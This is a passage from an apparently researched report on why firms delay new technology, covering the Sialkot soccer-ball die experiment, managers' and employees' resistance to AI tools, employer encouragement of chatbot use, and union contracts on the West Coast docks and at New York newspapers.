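A standard ball has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels. Workers called cutters stamp them out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Pentagons, unlike hexagons, do not fit together without gaps, so cutters using the usual die wasted 20–24% of each sheet when cutting them. One of the researchers noticed a different cutting pattern in a video of a Chinese factory and helped design a die to match. The new die raised the yield from about 250 pentagons a sheet to at least 272.

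The median firm could expect to cut its total costs by 0.82%, even if cutting pentagons took twice as long and it paid for all the extra time. That saving is useful in an industry with profit margins of about 8%. Equipping a cutter cost at most about $208, which the median firm would recover in 43 days.

In May 2012 Atkin and colleagues gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. Each firm also got a half-hour demonstration, which ended once its own cutter had cut 272 pentagons from one sheet. Another 18 firms received $300 in cash, the price of the die, and 79 received nothing. The researchers had expected the 35 firms to adopt the die quickly and had planned to study how it spread to the others. By August 2013, 15 months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. One of the 79 firms had bought the die and also made more than 1,000 balls with it, but none of the firms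 that received cash had done so.

When the researchers asked firms with the die why they were not using it, 10 of the 18 that answered said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling. The cutters were unwilling because of how they were paid. Of the 85 firms in the initial survey, 79 paid them by the piece, so a cutter earned nothing for saving material and lost money by working more slowly. Pentagons take about a third of cutting time. If they took twice as long, a cutter would need a third more time per ball and earn a quarter less per hour, losing nearly $40 of about $150 a month. The median owner stood to save about $149 a month per cutter even after making up the lost pay, but few owners offered to do so.

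Cutters also controlled what owners knew about the die. One owner told the research team that it yielded only two to four extra pentagons a sheet. His cutter privately told the team that the true figure was 10 to 12, but repeated "only 2 to 4" when the owner asked. The owner had him cut a sheet on the spot, he got 275 pentagons in 2 minutes 25 seconds, and the firm adopted the die. Ten owners said they had consulted their head cutter. All three firms where the cutter recommended the die adopted it, and four of the six where the cutter advised against it did not.

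Atkin and colleagues use a model to explain why owners trusted cutters who had an obvious reason to mislead them. In the model, a new die may be slower with no savings, slower with savings, or faster. Owner and cutter both reject the first kind and welcome the last, so the cutter's advice is useful most of the time, and the owner follows it even though it is wrong about slower dies that save material. The adoption of an earlier, faster die fits this model. In the 1990s, Sialkot's firms replaced dies that cut one pentagon with dies that cut two. All 14 owners who could remember the timing had adopted the new dies within six months of hearing about them, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance.

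In September 2013 the researchers tested the explanation by randomly dividing the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. The 16 control firms got a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. The other 15 also got an explanation of the conflict of interest and an offer to pay one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings each. To collect the full $150, the cutter had a month to show the owner that they could cut 272 pentagons from a sheet in three minutes. Tested cutters took 27% longer per sheet than with the old die, far less than the 100% allowed for in the cost estimates.

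Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted. Over the next six months, five firms with the offer adopted and no control firms did, though one control firm did later. After adjusting for the firms' size and history, the offer raised the probability of adoption by 32 percentage points at six months and 27 points at a year. With so few firms, chance is a serious concern, so the researchers calculated the effect for every other way the draw could have divided the firms. None would have produced a larger effect at six months, and about 6% would have at a year.

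Atkin and colleagues think it unlikely that the payments simply covered a cost that was holding firms back, since costs large enough to explain why so few firms adopted at first would have been much larger than a subsidy of about $320. In their simulations, such a subsidy raises adoption by one to ten percentage points if owners thought the die had at least a 5% chance of working. The simulated effect comes close to the observed one only if owners were 99% sure the die did not work, which is implausible after a demonstration in their own factory. It is harder to rule out that the offer persuaded owners that the researchers believed in the die. The offer also combined a bonus, an explanation and a test in front of the owner, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from the money alone.

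It also does not explain why owners had not fixed the problem themselves. The most common answer, from six of 18 owners, was that workers would expect more such payments in future. Some of the others said workers would think the payments unfair, and some said they had not thought of the idea.

### What the experiment implies for offices

The experiment shows that employees can hold back a profitable technology for more than a year by influencing what the owner believes, even in competitive export firms with a median of about 25 workers. They can do this without collective bargaining, since the firms had no unions, according to the 2014 draft of *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*. But eight of the 13 firms that received the offer still had not adopted the technology after six months, and five of those had turned the offer down. One cutter thought the bonus "not worth all the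 tensions in future." Incentives explain part of the delay in Sialkot, but the experiment was too small to measure how much.

The people resisting were cutters. In a large company, a department head who resists may also control the budget and the trial, which should make blocking easier. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey experiment to study whether middle managers act as gatekeepers for AI. The stakes may also be higher in an office. The die put part of a cutter's pay at risk but not the job, since it needed slightly more cutting labour. A month's salary would not make up for the loss a lawyer faces if they expect their career to end.

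Salaries give workers less reason to resist. A salaried paralegal who takes longer while learning a tool usually earns the same that month. One of Sialkot's largest firms, the one that bought the die for itself, paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus. An AI tool that makes salaried people's own work easier resembles the faster die of the 1990s, which met almost no resistance. This fits the finding by Bick and colleagues that AI use tends to be unexpectedly high where workers have a lot of autonomy. Resistance is more likely when the tool lets the company cut staff or transfers employees' knowledge to their employer. In its summary of a 2026 working paper on the ownership of expertise, Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute says resistance may result whenever AI shifts knowledge, bargaining power or control.

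Evidence of deliberate obstruction in offices is much weaker. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 30% of those who admitted sabotage said their main motive was fear of losing their job. They make up less than a tenth of all the workers surveyed, and both the sabotage and the motive are self-reported.

The bonus would be hardest to copy. An owner in Sialkot could verify the die's value by watching one sheet for three minutes and counting. No comparable test shows how many bad clauses a contract tool misses, or whether a lawyer tried to make it work. *When Less Is More* (2026), a study of incentives for AI use, starts from the difficulty of observing the returns to individual uses. Firms may instead reward something they can count, such as the number of interactions with the tool. Too low a target may not get people past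 the effort of learning, and too high a one may lead them to meet the number without using the tool productively. A legal department could then report heavy use while its lawyers still read every contract by hand.

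## What managers do about AI

A manager who blocks an AI tool may leave no record of it, so researchers have had to rely on indirect evidence of how often this happens. They have asked managers about their plans and compared how much workers use AI under employers with different policies.

### An experiment with 2,000 managers

In November 2025, Merritt and colleagues recruited about 2,000 managers through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Half were in the United States and half in Britain, and each supervised at least one person. After answering questions about their teams, the managers watched one of three randomly assigned videos, each about two minutes long. One summarized research on how AI raises productivity. Another summarized evidence on which occupations AI could affect and on its early effects on jobs. The control video gave general facts about AI companies,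 such as where they are headquartered. Merritt and colleagues registered their main outcomes and analyses in advance, so they could not pick the most striking results afterwards.

The managers then rated, on five-point scales, how likely they were to introduce, expand, reduce or halt AI in their teams, and whether they would argue for more or less of it in their organization. Those who had seen the video on job displacement scored 0.40 standard deviations lower than the control group on intended adoption and 0.44 lower on advocacy. A difference of this size means that about two in three of these managers scored below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group.

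The productivity video had no significant average effect on any outcome, probably because most managers already favored AI. Before the videos, more than 70% had a positive view of AI, about 70% expected their team to use more of it over the coming year, and fewer than 3% expected it to use less. The productivity video did raise advocacy by about 0.2 standard deviations among managers whose teams rarely used AI. The displacement video had similar effects on most kinds of managers and firms.

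These results measure intentions that managers stated minutes after watching a video. A manager who moves one step down from "extremely likely" to expand AI may still buy the same software, and Merritt and colleagues leave to future research whether the stated intentions lead to different decisions. Some participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Participants had the same reason to do this after the productivity video, but almost nobody's answers changed. This counts against the explanation, although managers who were already optimistic had less room to move up. Prolific's members also tend to be more comfortable with digital tools than the general population.

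The motive is harder to identify. The displacement video also lowered managers' plans for headcount by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly among the Americans, and had no detectable effect on their willingness to argue for hiring or against layoffs. Managers who wanted to protect their departments should have held on to their staff while slowing AI. Lower perceived benefits and higher perceived risks statistically account for about 70% of the fall in intended adoption and about 80% of the fall in advocacy. Most of the managers seem to have become more cautious in general. Adoption plans did fall more among managers who had expected to hire, which fits the fear of running a smaller department. But Merritt and colleagues checked several characteristics, and a single difference could be chance.

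Only 13% of the managers expected AI to displace labour, while more than half expected it to make their workers more productive. The experiment therefore hints at what could happen if more managers came to see AI as a threat to jobs. Resistance might then grow as the technology improves. A two-minute video is weak evidence for that, but forecasters commonly assume the opposite, that obstacles to a new technology fade as it matures.

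### Encouragement from employers

Employers can also slow the spread of AI by giving no guidance about it. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses data from the Gallup Workforce Panel, which has surveyed more than 30,000 American employees since 2023. The share who used AI at work at least a few times a week rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026. Employees who said their organization had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI that often than similar employees who did not. No other workplace practice Makridis examined, including trust in leadership, had a comparably strong link to frequent use.

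The link is a correlation, and some of the causation probably runs the other way. People who use AI every day have more reason to notice a strategy, and companies where AI is useful have more reason to write one. Makridis finds that employees who have recently had meaningful feedback are more likely to report a clear strategy, and concludes that they judge strategy more by their managers' behavior than by a policy document. The panel follows the same people over time, which helps answer some of the paper's other questions, but the 27-point figure compares different people. Makridis works for Gallup, which advises companies on management.

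About a quarter of employees strongly agree that their employer has communicated a clear AI strategy. If such a strategy caused the entire 27-point gap in frequent use, communicating one to everyone else would raise frequent use by about 20 points, from 27% to 47%. This is a rough upper limit, and more than half of employees would still use AI less than a few times a week.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) draws on a late 2024 survey of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including lawyers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. Statistics Denmark sent out the invitations, which allowed the researchers to check the sample against official records. They compared workers in the same occupation with similar age, sex and experience. Among those whose employers did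 not encourage chatbots, 47% had used one for work, compared with 83% of those whose employers did. Daily use was 8% without encouragement and 21% with it.

The newer version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, separates the things an employer can do.

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot | 57% |
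| Provided training | 69% |
| Encouraged use | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

The figure in the first row is lower than 47%, presumably because the 47% included people whose employers had provided a chatbot or training without encouraging them to use AI. Daily use was 7% with no initiative, 18% with encouragement alone, and 28% with encouragement, a chatbot and training.

Telling staff that they may and should use a chatbot costs almost nothing, so budgets cannot easily explain why some employers do it and others don't. Firm characteristics such as age, productivity and ownership don't explain much either, accounting for only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation. A study of resistance needs to compare organizations that would gain about the same from AI but treat it differently, and these Danish workplaces therefore come fairly close to what it needs.

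The surveys do not show why an employer held back. The data would look the same whether a manager feared for the department, an executive had not yet addressed the question, or a company had little use for chatbots. About 43% of workers said their employer encouraged chatbots, 21% said it allowed them and 6% said it banned them. The remaining 30% reported none of these, so silence was much more common than prohibition. Bans persisted in some occupations that handle sensitive data or need great accuracy, such as financial advice and law. A law firm that bans public chatbots may be protecting its clients, in which case the ban is not internal resistance.

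Humlum and Vestergaard call their estimates descriptive, but the pattern is fairly robust. It holds when they control for firm characteristics and each worker's detailed tasks, and when they use co-workers' reports of the employer's policy. They also cite an experiment by Dillon and colleagues that offered Microsoft's Copilot assistant to randomly chosen workers. Among workers given access, the firm they worked for was a key determinant of whether they took it up.

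If the whole Danish difference were causal, encouragement from every employer would have raised average daily use in these occupations from about 14% to 21% in late 2024. A forecast should take an increase of half seriously, but about four in five workers would still not have used a chatbot every day, in occupations chosen because chatbots suit them.

### Management in Europe and the United States

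The link between employers' behaviour and AI use also appears across countries. For *Mind the Gap* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in 2025 and again in early 2026. In the second round, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of Europeans. Differences in occupation, industry, firm size, age, education and sex account for 55% of the average gap, and adding whether employers encourage AI statistically explains nearly all of it. Even among workers who had neither training nor tools from their employer, 47% of those who were encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10% of those who were not.

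Countries with better-managed firms use more AI. Researchers score management through interviews about practices such as setting targets and rewarding good work. Across the eight European countries with suitable data, these scores have a correlation of 0.81 with the share of firms using AI, but the sample is small and the scores come from manufacturing firms in 2013–14. Firmer evidence comes from Britain, where 20% of firms in the top tenth for management practices used AI in 2023, compared with 2% in the bottom tenth. Among workers in the seven-country survey, the advantage of a well-managed employer disappears once encouragement, tools and training are taken into account, so good management seems to help mainly by providing these.

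But Americans also use more AI in their own time, when managers have no say. Demirer (2026), in *Discussion of “Mind the Gap”*, puts personal use at 61% in the United States and between 43% and 55% in the European countries, and suggests that people who do not use AI at home are less likely to use it at work. Bick and colleagues find a wider gap at work, where the American rate exceeds the European ones by 18–68%, compared with 11–41% for private use. Something about workplaces seems to widen the gap. Managers are one possible cause, and Demirer points to regulation as another, citing a finding that European firms' use of information technology fell by 20% relative to American firms after the EU's data protection law took effect.

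### Paying for use, and hiding it

If managers and workers hold back because they don't personally benefit from AI, an employer could pay them to use it or penalize them for not using it. *When Less Is More* describes a large Chinese medical-device company that tried penalties. In March 2025, it gave about 5,000 office, sales and technical staff an AI assistant that could search its internal documents. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes instead of 40 to 60. After a month, only 14.8% of employees had tried it.

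The company then required every employee to submit 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine of about 2% of monthly pay for repeated failures. Another 31% of employees used the assistant for the first time in April and 9% in May, which brought the total to about 55%. But much of the activity was worthless. Of those who used the tool, 95% submitted 220 queries or fewer, and 12% submitted exactly 200. The researchers, who could read the queries, found that 31% were repeated, personal or otherwise off-task. Many employees left their queries until the end of the month.

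In July, headquarters cut the target to 100. Branches made the change at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had switched with those that had not. The lower target reduced queries by 30%. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the decline, and useful queries hardly changed. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the more than 500 sales staff whose individual results the company recorded. The timing was not random, but sales had followed similar trends in both groups before the switch, so the estimate is reasonably credible. The fine got people to try the tool, but it also made them spend time pretending to use it.

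Employees may also avoid AI for fear of how it looks, as Almog found in the image-sorting experiment. Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator could see only their accuracy, and in 26.2% when the evaluator could also see how often they switched. Accuracy was also lower in the second group, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. The workers knew that the evaluator had been told to judge them only on expected accuracy. A third group also heard that the evaluator had been assured of their strong record on the platform, but they switched to the AI's answer just as rarely as the second group.

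Workers' fear of being judged for relying on AI was reasonable. Almog later hired some of the same workers to rate others and paid them according to the accuracy of a person they rated, so they had no financial reason to care how much anyone relied on AI. They still marked people down for it. Accepting three more of the AI's recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting one answer wrong. These raters were freelancers doing a short task, so real managers may behave differently. But if managers share this tendency, their staff will hide or avoid AI even in companies that officially support it.

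The penalty probably falls most heavily on junior staff. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, reviews earlier research in which evaluators judged novices more harshly than established professionals for work that seemed to come from AI. Experienced workers could sometimes present the same behaviour as sophisticated. Many workers in these studies hid their AI use. Fear of being judged may also help explain why encouragement from managers is associated with much more AI use than access to a company chatbot is, since a manager who openly supports AI makes it safer to be seen using it.

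### Surveys that report sabotage

Much stronger claims about resistance come from a survey that was widely covered in April 2026. Writer (2026), a company that sells AI agents to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence questioned 1,200 employees and 1,200 senior executives. According to Writer, 29% of the employees "are actively sabotaging their company's AI strategy". The share was 44% among Gen Z employees, up from 41% a year earlier according to EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans*.

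"Sabotage" here covers acts with opposite effects on AI use. Fortune (2026) lists refusing to use AI and tampering with performance reviews to make it look less effective, and Law (2026) adds deliberately producing poor output to discredit it. These acts slow deployment. Fortune also lists entering company information into public AI tools and using AI tools that the employer has not approved, which means these employees are using more AI than the company planned. A paralegal who pastes a supplier's contract into a public chatbot may be creating a serious security problem, but is also using AI for exactly the work a contract tool is meant to do. The 29% figure counts both kinds of act, so it cannot measure resistance.

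Another problem is that all the respondents used AI at work. An earlier Writer survey of 1,600 Americans had the same rule for employees, and its report presents this as an advantage because people who have adopted AI can describe the experience. But the rule excludes anyone who refuses AI completely, which makes the survey unsuitable for estimating how many workers refuse it.

Writer has a commercial interest in how it frames the results. Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions Tension and Sabotage* (2025), which covers the previous year's survey, explains that Writer's product lets companies build and control their own AI applications. A company whose employees use unapproved public chatbots might reasonably respond by buying an approved system. This doesn't mean that Writer invented its numbers, and some employees surely did obstruct AI. But the same survey found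 that 86% of employees had benefited from AI, according to EMARKETER, which is hard to reconcile with a large revolt. The executives' answers, such as the 76% who call sabotage a serious threat, are evidence of what executives worry about.

### Opposed, overloaded or uninstructed

Managers who do nothing about AI may lack time or may not have been told what the company wants, rather than object to it. *Middle managers are carrying AI change that executives aren't ready to lead* (Lin, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry of more than 1,300 senior and human-resources leaders. Only 6% thought their top executives were fully prepared to lead an AI transformation, and two-thirds expected managers to spend more time helping their teams through change than overseeing daily work. Susan De La Vega of Korn Ferry told Lin that managers often end up defending AI mandates "that they had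 no say in". Many managers also now have larger teams because companies have been removing layers of management.

Korn Ferry sells advice on this sort of problem, so its survey deserves the same caution as Writer's, but Gallup's figures are consistent with it. In May 2026, 47% of American employees said their employer had begun to introduce AI tools, but only 25% said it had communicated a clear plan. So nearly half of the workers at companies introducing AI, at a minimum, have heard no clear plan. Some of Writer's results also fit this reading better than they fit sabotage. In Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 75% of executives say their company's AI strategy is "more for show" than real guidance. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that executives and employees in an earlier Writer survey disagreed about whether a plan existed.

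The Chinese medical-device company provides an unusually clear example of delay without opposition. Headquarters announced the lower target in a memo instead of a formal notice. According to *When Less Is More*, 19 branches switched at once. Others treated the memo as a guideline and waited for confirmation, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December, five months later. Local managers had no obvious reason to prefer the old target, which their own staff had complained about. The delay still counts as internal resistance under this report's definition because it lost the company sales, but a clearer memo would probably have prevented most of it.

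Managers also use AI more than the people they manage. In the Gallup data that Makridis analysed, the percentage using it at least a few times a week in late 2025 was in the low 40s among senior leaders, around 30 among supervisors, and in the low 20s among employees who manage nobody. Merritt and colleagues found that managers with more authority over decisions more strongly intended to adopt AI. If managers mostly used their authority to block AI, one would expect the reverse.

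However, a manager's own use of AI is weak evidence about the decisions that matter most. The head of a legal department may happily use a chatbot to draft emails and still stall a contract tool that would cut the department's staff by a third. Surveys of whether managers use or like AI do not separate personal use from support for such tools.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Delay from missing guidance or lack of time should shrink as companies learn what works and tell their staff, so adoption would come later but reach the same level. Opposition based on job losses could increase as AI becomes able to do more of a department's work. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 fits the first explanation better: few managers plan to cut back on AI, outright bans were rare in Denmark, and simple encouragement is associated with much higher use. But most of that evidence concerns chatbots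 and other assistants that leave the department intact. The best evidence on how managers respond when they expect AI to eliminate jobs is still the displacement video, and managers who saw it pulled back.

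## How union contracts delay, price or permit automation

The cutters in Sialkot had no union, so they could slow the new die only by persuading the owner that it was not worth using. A union contract, which sets pay and conditions for a group of workers for a fixed period, can give workers a formal right to slow or refuse a technology, and this can hold automation back for years. An employer who wants the technology can also pay the workers to give up that right, which can let automation go ahead.

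### What a contract can require

| Clause | What the employer must do | Usual effect on automation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the union in advance | A short delay of known length |
| Consultation | Discuss the change, then decide | A short delay, perhaps with changes to the plan |
| Consent | Get the union's agreement | Can stop adoption while the clause lasts |
| Work rule | Keep a set number or type of worker on a task, or use set equipment | Can remove the saving, which stops adoption without a ban |
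| Job or income guarantee | Keep current workers on, or pay them if their work disappears | Raises the price at first, less so as people leave |
| Gain sharing | Pay workers part of the saving | Raises the price for as long as the clause lasts |

Consultation clauses and consent clauses differ in what happens when talks fail. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), a contract for US West Coast docks, has a consultation clause that requires employers to discuss the staffing of any new method with the union. If they cannot agree, the employers may use the staffing they proposed while the dispute goes through the grievance procedure. Under a consent clause, the old method would continue in the meantime.

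A work rule can block automation as effectively as a veto, even if it does not mention technology. Freeman (2021), in *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, a history of New York unions, describes a crewless subway train that the city's Transit Authority planned to test on the 42nd Street shuttle. The transit union threatened a general strike, and the contract of December 1961 put a motorman on board during the trial. The authority found the savings disappointing and eventually abandoned the train. The motorman may not have been the only reason, but with him on board the authority could not save a driver's wages.

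A job guarantee delays the savings from automation. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, a company that promises to lay nobody off saves only 10% of the old wage bill after one year and 41% after five. Income guarantees work in a similar way. In 1982, Ford agreed to pay laid-off workers with at least 15 years' service until they could retire or turned 62, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Collective bargaining in 1982* (1983). An employer already bound by either kind of guarantee gains less from automating and has less reason to hurry, but one that offers a guarantee in exchange for the right to automate may be able to start years earlier.

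### Bargaining over the saving

Suppose an insurer employs unionized clerks to process claims. New software would cost $2 million to set up and save $1 million a year in wages until it became obsolete five years from now. Ignoring interest, the company would gain $3 million by starting now. The contract lets the union delay the software for two years, which would leave three years of savings and a gain of $1 million. Displaced clerks would find other work but together earn $300,000 a year less.

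The two-year delay would cost the company $2 million and be worth $600,000 to the clerks. Any payment between those sums, in exchange for starting now, leaves both sides better off than the delay would. If they meet in the middle, the company pays $1.3 million and keeps a gain of $1.7 million. In general, the payment is

P = T × [w + β(s − w)]

where T is the number of years the union can hold the technology off, s is the company's saving per year, and w is the workers' loss per year. β, between 0 and 1, is the share of the difference that the workers win, which depends on things like how long each side could survive a strike. In the example T is 2, w is $0.3 million, s is $1 million and β is one half.

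In this example, the union's power to delay changes who gets the saving but causes no delay, so a forecaster should not assume that every company with a consent clause will adopt late. The payment can also be small if workers have little to lose. Freeman reports that the Communications Workers of America never opposed new technology in the telephone industry, where the business was growing so fast that operators could move to other jobs, which means their w was close to zero.

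Delay happens when bargaining fails. The clerks don't know how much the software would save, and the company has reason to understate it. The clerks may doubt that the company will keep its promises once the software is running, or the older ones may want pensions while the younger ones want jobs. Bargaining can also fail because the software saves too little. If it cost $500,000 to set up and saved $200,000 a year, it would still pay for itself, but a two-year delay would cost the company only $400,000 and be worth $600,000 to the clerks. No payment would satisfy both sides, so the union would use its full two years.

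The timing of the bargaining also affects whether the company automates. Suppose the union can reopen negotiations after the company has spent the $2 million on set-up. The company cannot get that money back, so the two sides now bargain over the whole $5 million saving. If the union wins half, the company gets $2.5 million after spending $2 million. If set-up had cost $3 million, the software would still have saved $2 million more than it cost, but the company would have lost $500,000. Expecting that loss, it would not have bought the software. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A long contract that fixes the price in advance can solve it.

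In 1965, the New York Post spent weeks trying to install a typesetting computer, according to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*, but the printers' union insisted on half of the wage savings. The publisher, Dorothy Schiff, refused to pay out anything while the paper's finances were weak, and got rid of the computer. The project may not have been worthwhile for the Post, which would have had to pay for the machine out of its half of the savings.

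Unions can also encourage automation, since higher wages make replacing workers more profitable. If the insurer's union had raised wages by 15%, for example, the software would save $5.75 million over five years.

| | Company's part of the five-year saving, which is also the most it would pay for set-up |
|---|---|
| No union | $5.0 million |
| Union wages, no union say over technology | $5.75 million |
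| Union wages, and the union takes half the saving afterwards | $2.9 million |

A company that pays a union wage premium saves more by automating, so it would buy software that a nonunion company would find too expensive. But the union may claim part of the saving after the company has invested, which discourages investment. With a 15% wage premium, the two effects cancel out if the union can claim about 13% of the saving, and above that share the union discourages automation on balance. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether unionized companies will automate sooner or later than others.

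### The West Coast docks, 1960

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) describes work rules that impeded mechanization on the Pacific Coast docks, where the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) represented dockworkers and the Pacific Maritime Association represented shipping lines and other employers. For some goods, a sling load could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. When cargo arrived on a pallet, workers had to unload it onto the pier and stack it on another pallet before loading it. Each hatch of a ship customarily had eight men, four of whom rested while the other four worked.

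Employers and the union began discussing how to share the gains from mechanization in the early 1950s, and the negotiations took most of a decade. In 1959 the employers agreed to put $1.5 million into a fund in exchange for permission to introduce labor-saving devices, but gangs stayed the same size until the two sides reached a final agreement. In May 1960 the employers offered a guaranteed wage in return for a free hand. The union accepted the principle, and the two sides spent another five months negotiating exactly what the employers would get and how much they would pay.

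The union's leaders also expected to lose their power to delay new technology. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history, they had realized they could resist it by "guerrilla warfare" for only so long before a showdown. In the bargaining formula, T was short and shrinking, which favours an early settlement at a modest price.

Under the agreement of October 18, 1960, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years, which brought the fund to $29 million with the earlier contribution. The money would pay for early retirement, lump sums at normal retirement, extra death and disability benefits, and a minimum weekly income for workers whose hours fell because of the new methods, but not because of weak trade. The agreement barred employers from laying off fully registered workers because of higher productivity.

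In return, the union gave up the old rules on handling cargo twice and on gang sizes, and the sling limit survived only where the work had not changed. The new minimum in the hold was four men if machines moved the cargo, but six for unloading and eight for loading if men moved it by hand, which gave employers another reason to use machines. Workers had to keep working during disputes, except over genuine health and safety issues. A stoppage that broke the agreement reduced the employers' payments by up to $13,650 a day, roughly one day's share of the $5 million.

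The $29 million comes to nearly $1,800 for each of the 16,428 longshoremen, clerks and foremen on the coast in 1958, although not all of them qualified. FoundSF puts the industry's savings between 1960 and 1966 at about $200 million, which would make the fund's share about a seventh. This share is a rough estimate and leaves out any savings that workers received through higher wages, but the employers clearly got a good deal.

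By 1975 the workforce had shrunk to 11,401, though restrictions on recruitment softened the effect on those who remained. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that productivity rose sharply after the agreement, but that the sharpest rise came with shipping containers in the late 1960s. The agreement therefore produced only part of the gain.

Containers also caused a new dispute, mainly because other workers could pack them away from the docks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* records a strike that closed the coast's ports for 134 days between July 1971 and February 1972, then the longest dock strike in American history. The settlement guaranteed fully registered workers 36 hours' pay a week, with the employers' liability capped at $5.2 million a year. It also included a tax of $1 a ton on containers that outsiders packed or unpacked near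 the ports, but a federal judge struck the tax down in May 1972. Under the 1960 agreement, employers had paid to end certain work rules for a period of years, but the change in technology was large enough to reopen negotiations over the price.

Employers in the East had a harder time than those on the West Coast. Stowe, in *Problems of Collective Bargaining and Dispute Settlement*, wrote that every contract renewal on the East and Gulf Coasts in ten years had brought a strike and a court injunction. According to Freeman, the union there resisted smaller gangs until 1964, when it accepted a gradual reduction in exchange for a guarantee of 1,600 hours' pay a year. The West Coast agreement had come four years earlier.

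But the effect of those four years is easy to exaggerate. Container service from New York began in 1956, and in 1966, two years after the union gave way, containers still carried only 3% of the port's general cargo. Freeman attributes the slow spread to the need for special ships and port facilities. A forecaster in 1960 who considered only the union would have missed the main cause of delay.

### New York newspapers, 1974

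New York's newspaper printers held out for longer. They set type on Linotype machines, which cast lines of text in hot metal. Punched paper tape, which someone outside the building could prepare, threatened this work because it could run a Linotype automatically. Photographic and computerized typesetting threatened it by eliminating the metal. The printers and their foremen belonged to Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, known as "Big Six". Freeman writes that the local had "a virtual veto over automation" even before it had one in writing.

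Under the printers' most notorious work rule, they reset advertisements that arrived ready for printing, then melted down the type (*Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*, 2019). Sherman's *The Long Goodbye* (2012) puts the cost to the city's publishers of this right to reset outside work at $1.2 million a year.

New York's newspaper printers went on strike on December 8, 1962, and the city's seven main daily papers stopped publishing for most or all of the next 114 days. The settlement allowed publishers to use typesetting tape within strict limits, banned layoffs due to tape and gave the unions a share of the savings. The New York Times had first hoped to move to computerized typesetting in 1964, but in April 1965 the publishers gave the printers a formal veto over automation machinery. According to Time, the mediator Theodore Kheel called the veto "a confession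 of failure" by the publishers.

The veto lost much of its value when publishers learned to publish without printers. Time's *Manhattan Project* describes an earlier dispute in which the Times produced a trial edition without them, hiring 350 typists and other extra staff at about $20,000 a week and printing a few hundred copies. In May 1974 the Daily News published without its printers during what Freeman calls a slowdown and Sherman calls a strike. Sherman says it could print two million copies a day. A Daily News printer told History Matters, an oral-history and teaching site, that members of other newspaper unions crossed the printers' picket lines and that some did the printers' work.

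On July 29, 1974, the printers' union signed an eleven-year contract that gave the New York Times and the Daily News an unlimited right to automate. Members approved it by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*. The contract guaranteed lifetime jobs to 1,785 printers, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Freeman reports that those who agreed to retire got $2,500 and that each worker got six months of paid leave. The retirement bonuses could have cost at most about $4.5 million, and the leave came to nearly 900 worker-years of wages.

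The terms were generous for a union whose strike had just failed to stop a newspaper, and the bargaining formula would predict a lower price. One possible reason is that the lifetime guarantee was cheaper than it sounded. Most of the printers were in their forties during the 1962 strike, so by 1974 they were in or near their fifties, and a large share would reach retirement age within the eleven years. Publishers may also have paid extra to avoid another long strike.

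The Times set its last issue on Linotypes on July 2, 1978, 14 years after its original target of 1964. Ten of those years came before the contract and four after it. The union caused at most ten years of delay. Computerized typesetting improved a lot in that decade, so a conversion begun in 1964 might have gone slowly or badly, and the Times needed four years even once it was free to automate. Still, the Los Angeles Times, which had no unions, was among the papers that hurried to install typesetting computers in the early 1960s, while New York publishers tried to do the same and could not. This is close to an ideal comparison for detecting resistance. I would attribute most of the ten years to the union, though the evidence does not support an exact figure.

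The effects of union contracts varied from place to place. *Bogus!* notes that some newspapers elsewhere broke their unions and others made successful early transitions. The Washington Post's printers also accepted lifetime guarantees in 1974. About a fifth took a buyout when the contract was signed, and the paper offered more buyouts every two or three years, according to the American Postal Workers Union (2003).

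The losses from the New York agreement fell mostly on people who never became printers, because the union could no longer bring young people into the trade. By 2012 only one printer with a guarantee was still on the Times payroll. This kind of agreement would be much more expensive with a young workforce, because an employer that made the same promise to clerks in their late twenties would be paying some of them for more than thirty years.

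## Measured effects of unions and works councils on robots and AI

New York's printers and the dockworkers of both coasts had unusually strong unions, so their histories show what organized workers can do but not what usually happens. Researchers have studied more typical cases by comparing thousands of workplaces with and without employee representation. Much of this research is European. Workers there often have a works council, an elected body of employees that the employer must by law inform, consult, or reach agreement with before making certain changes.

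### Works councils and new technology

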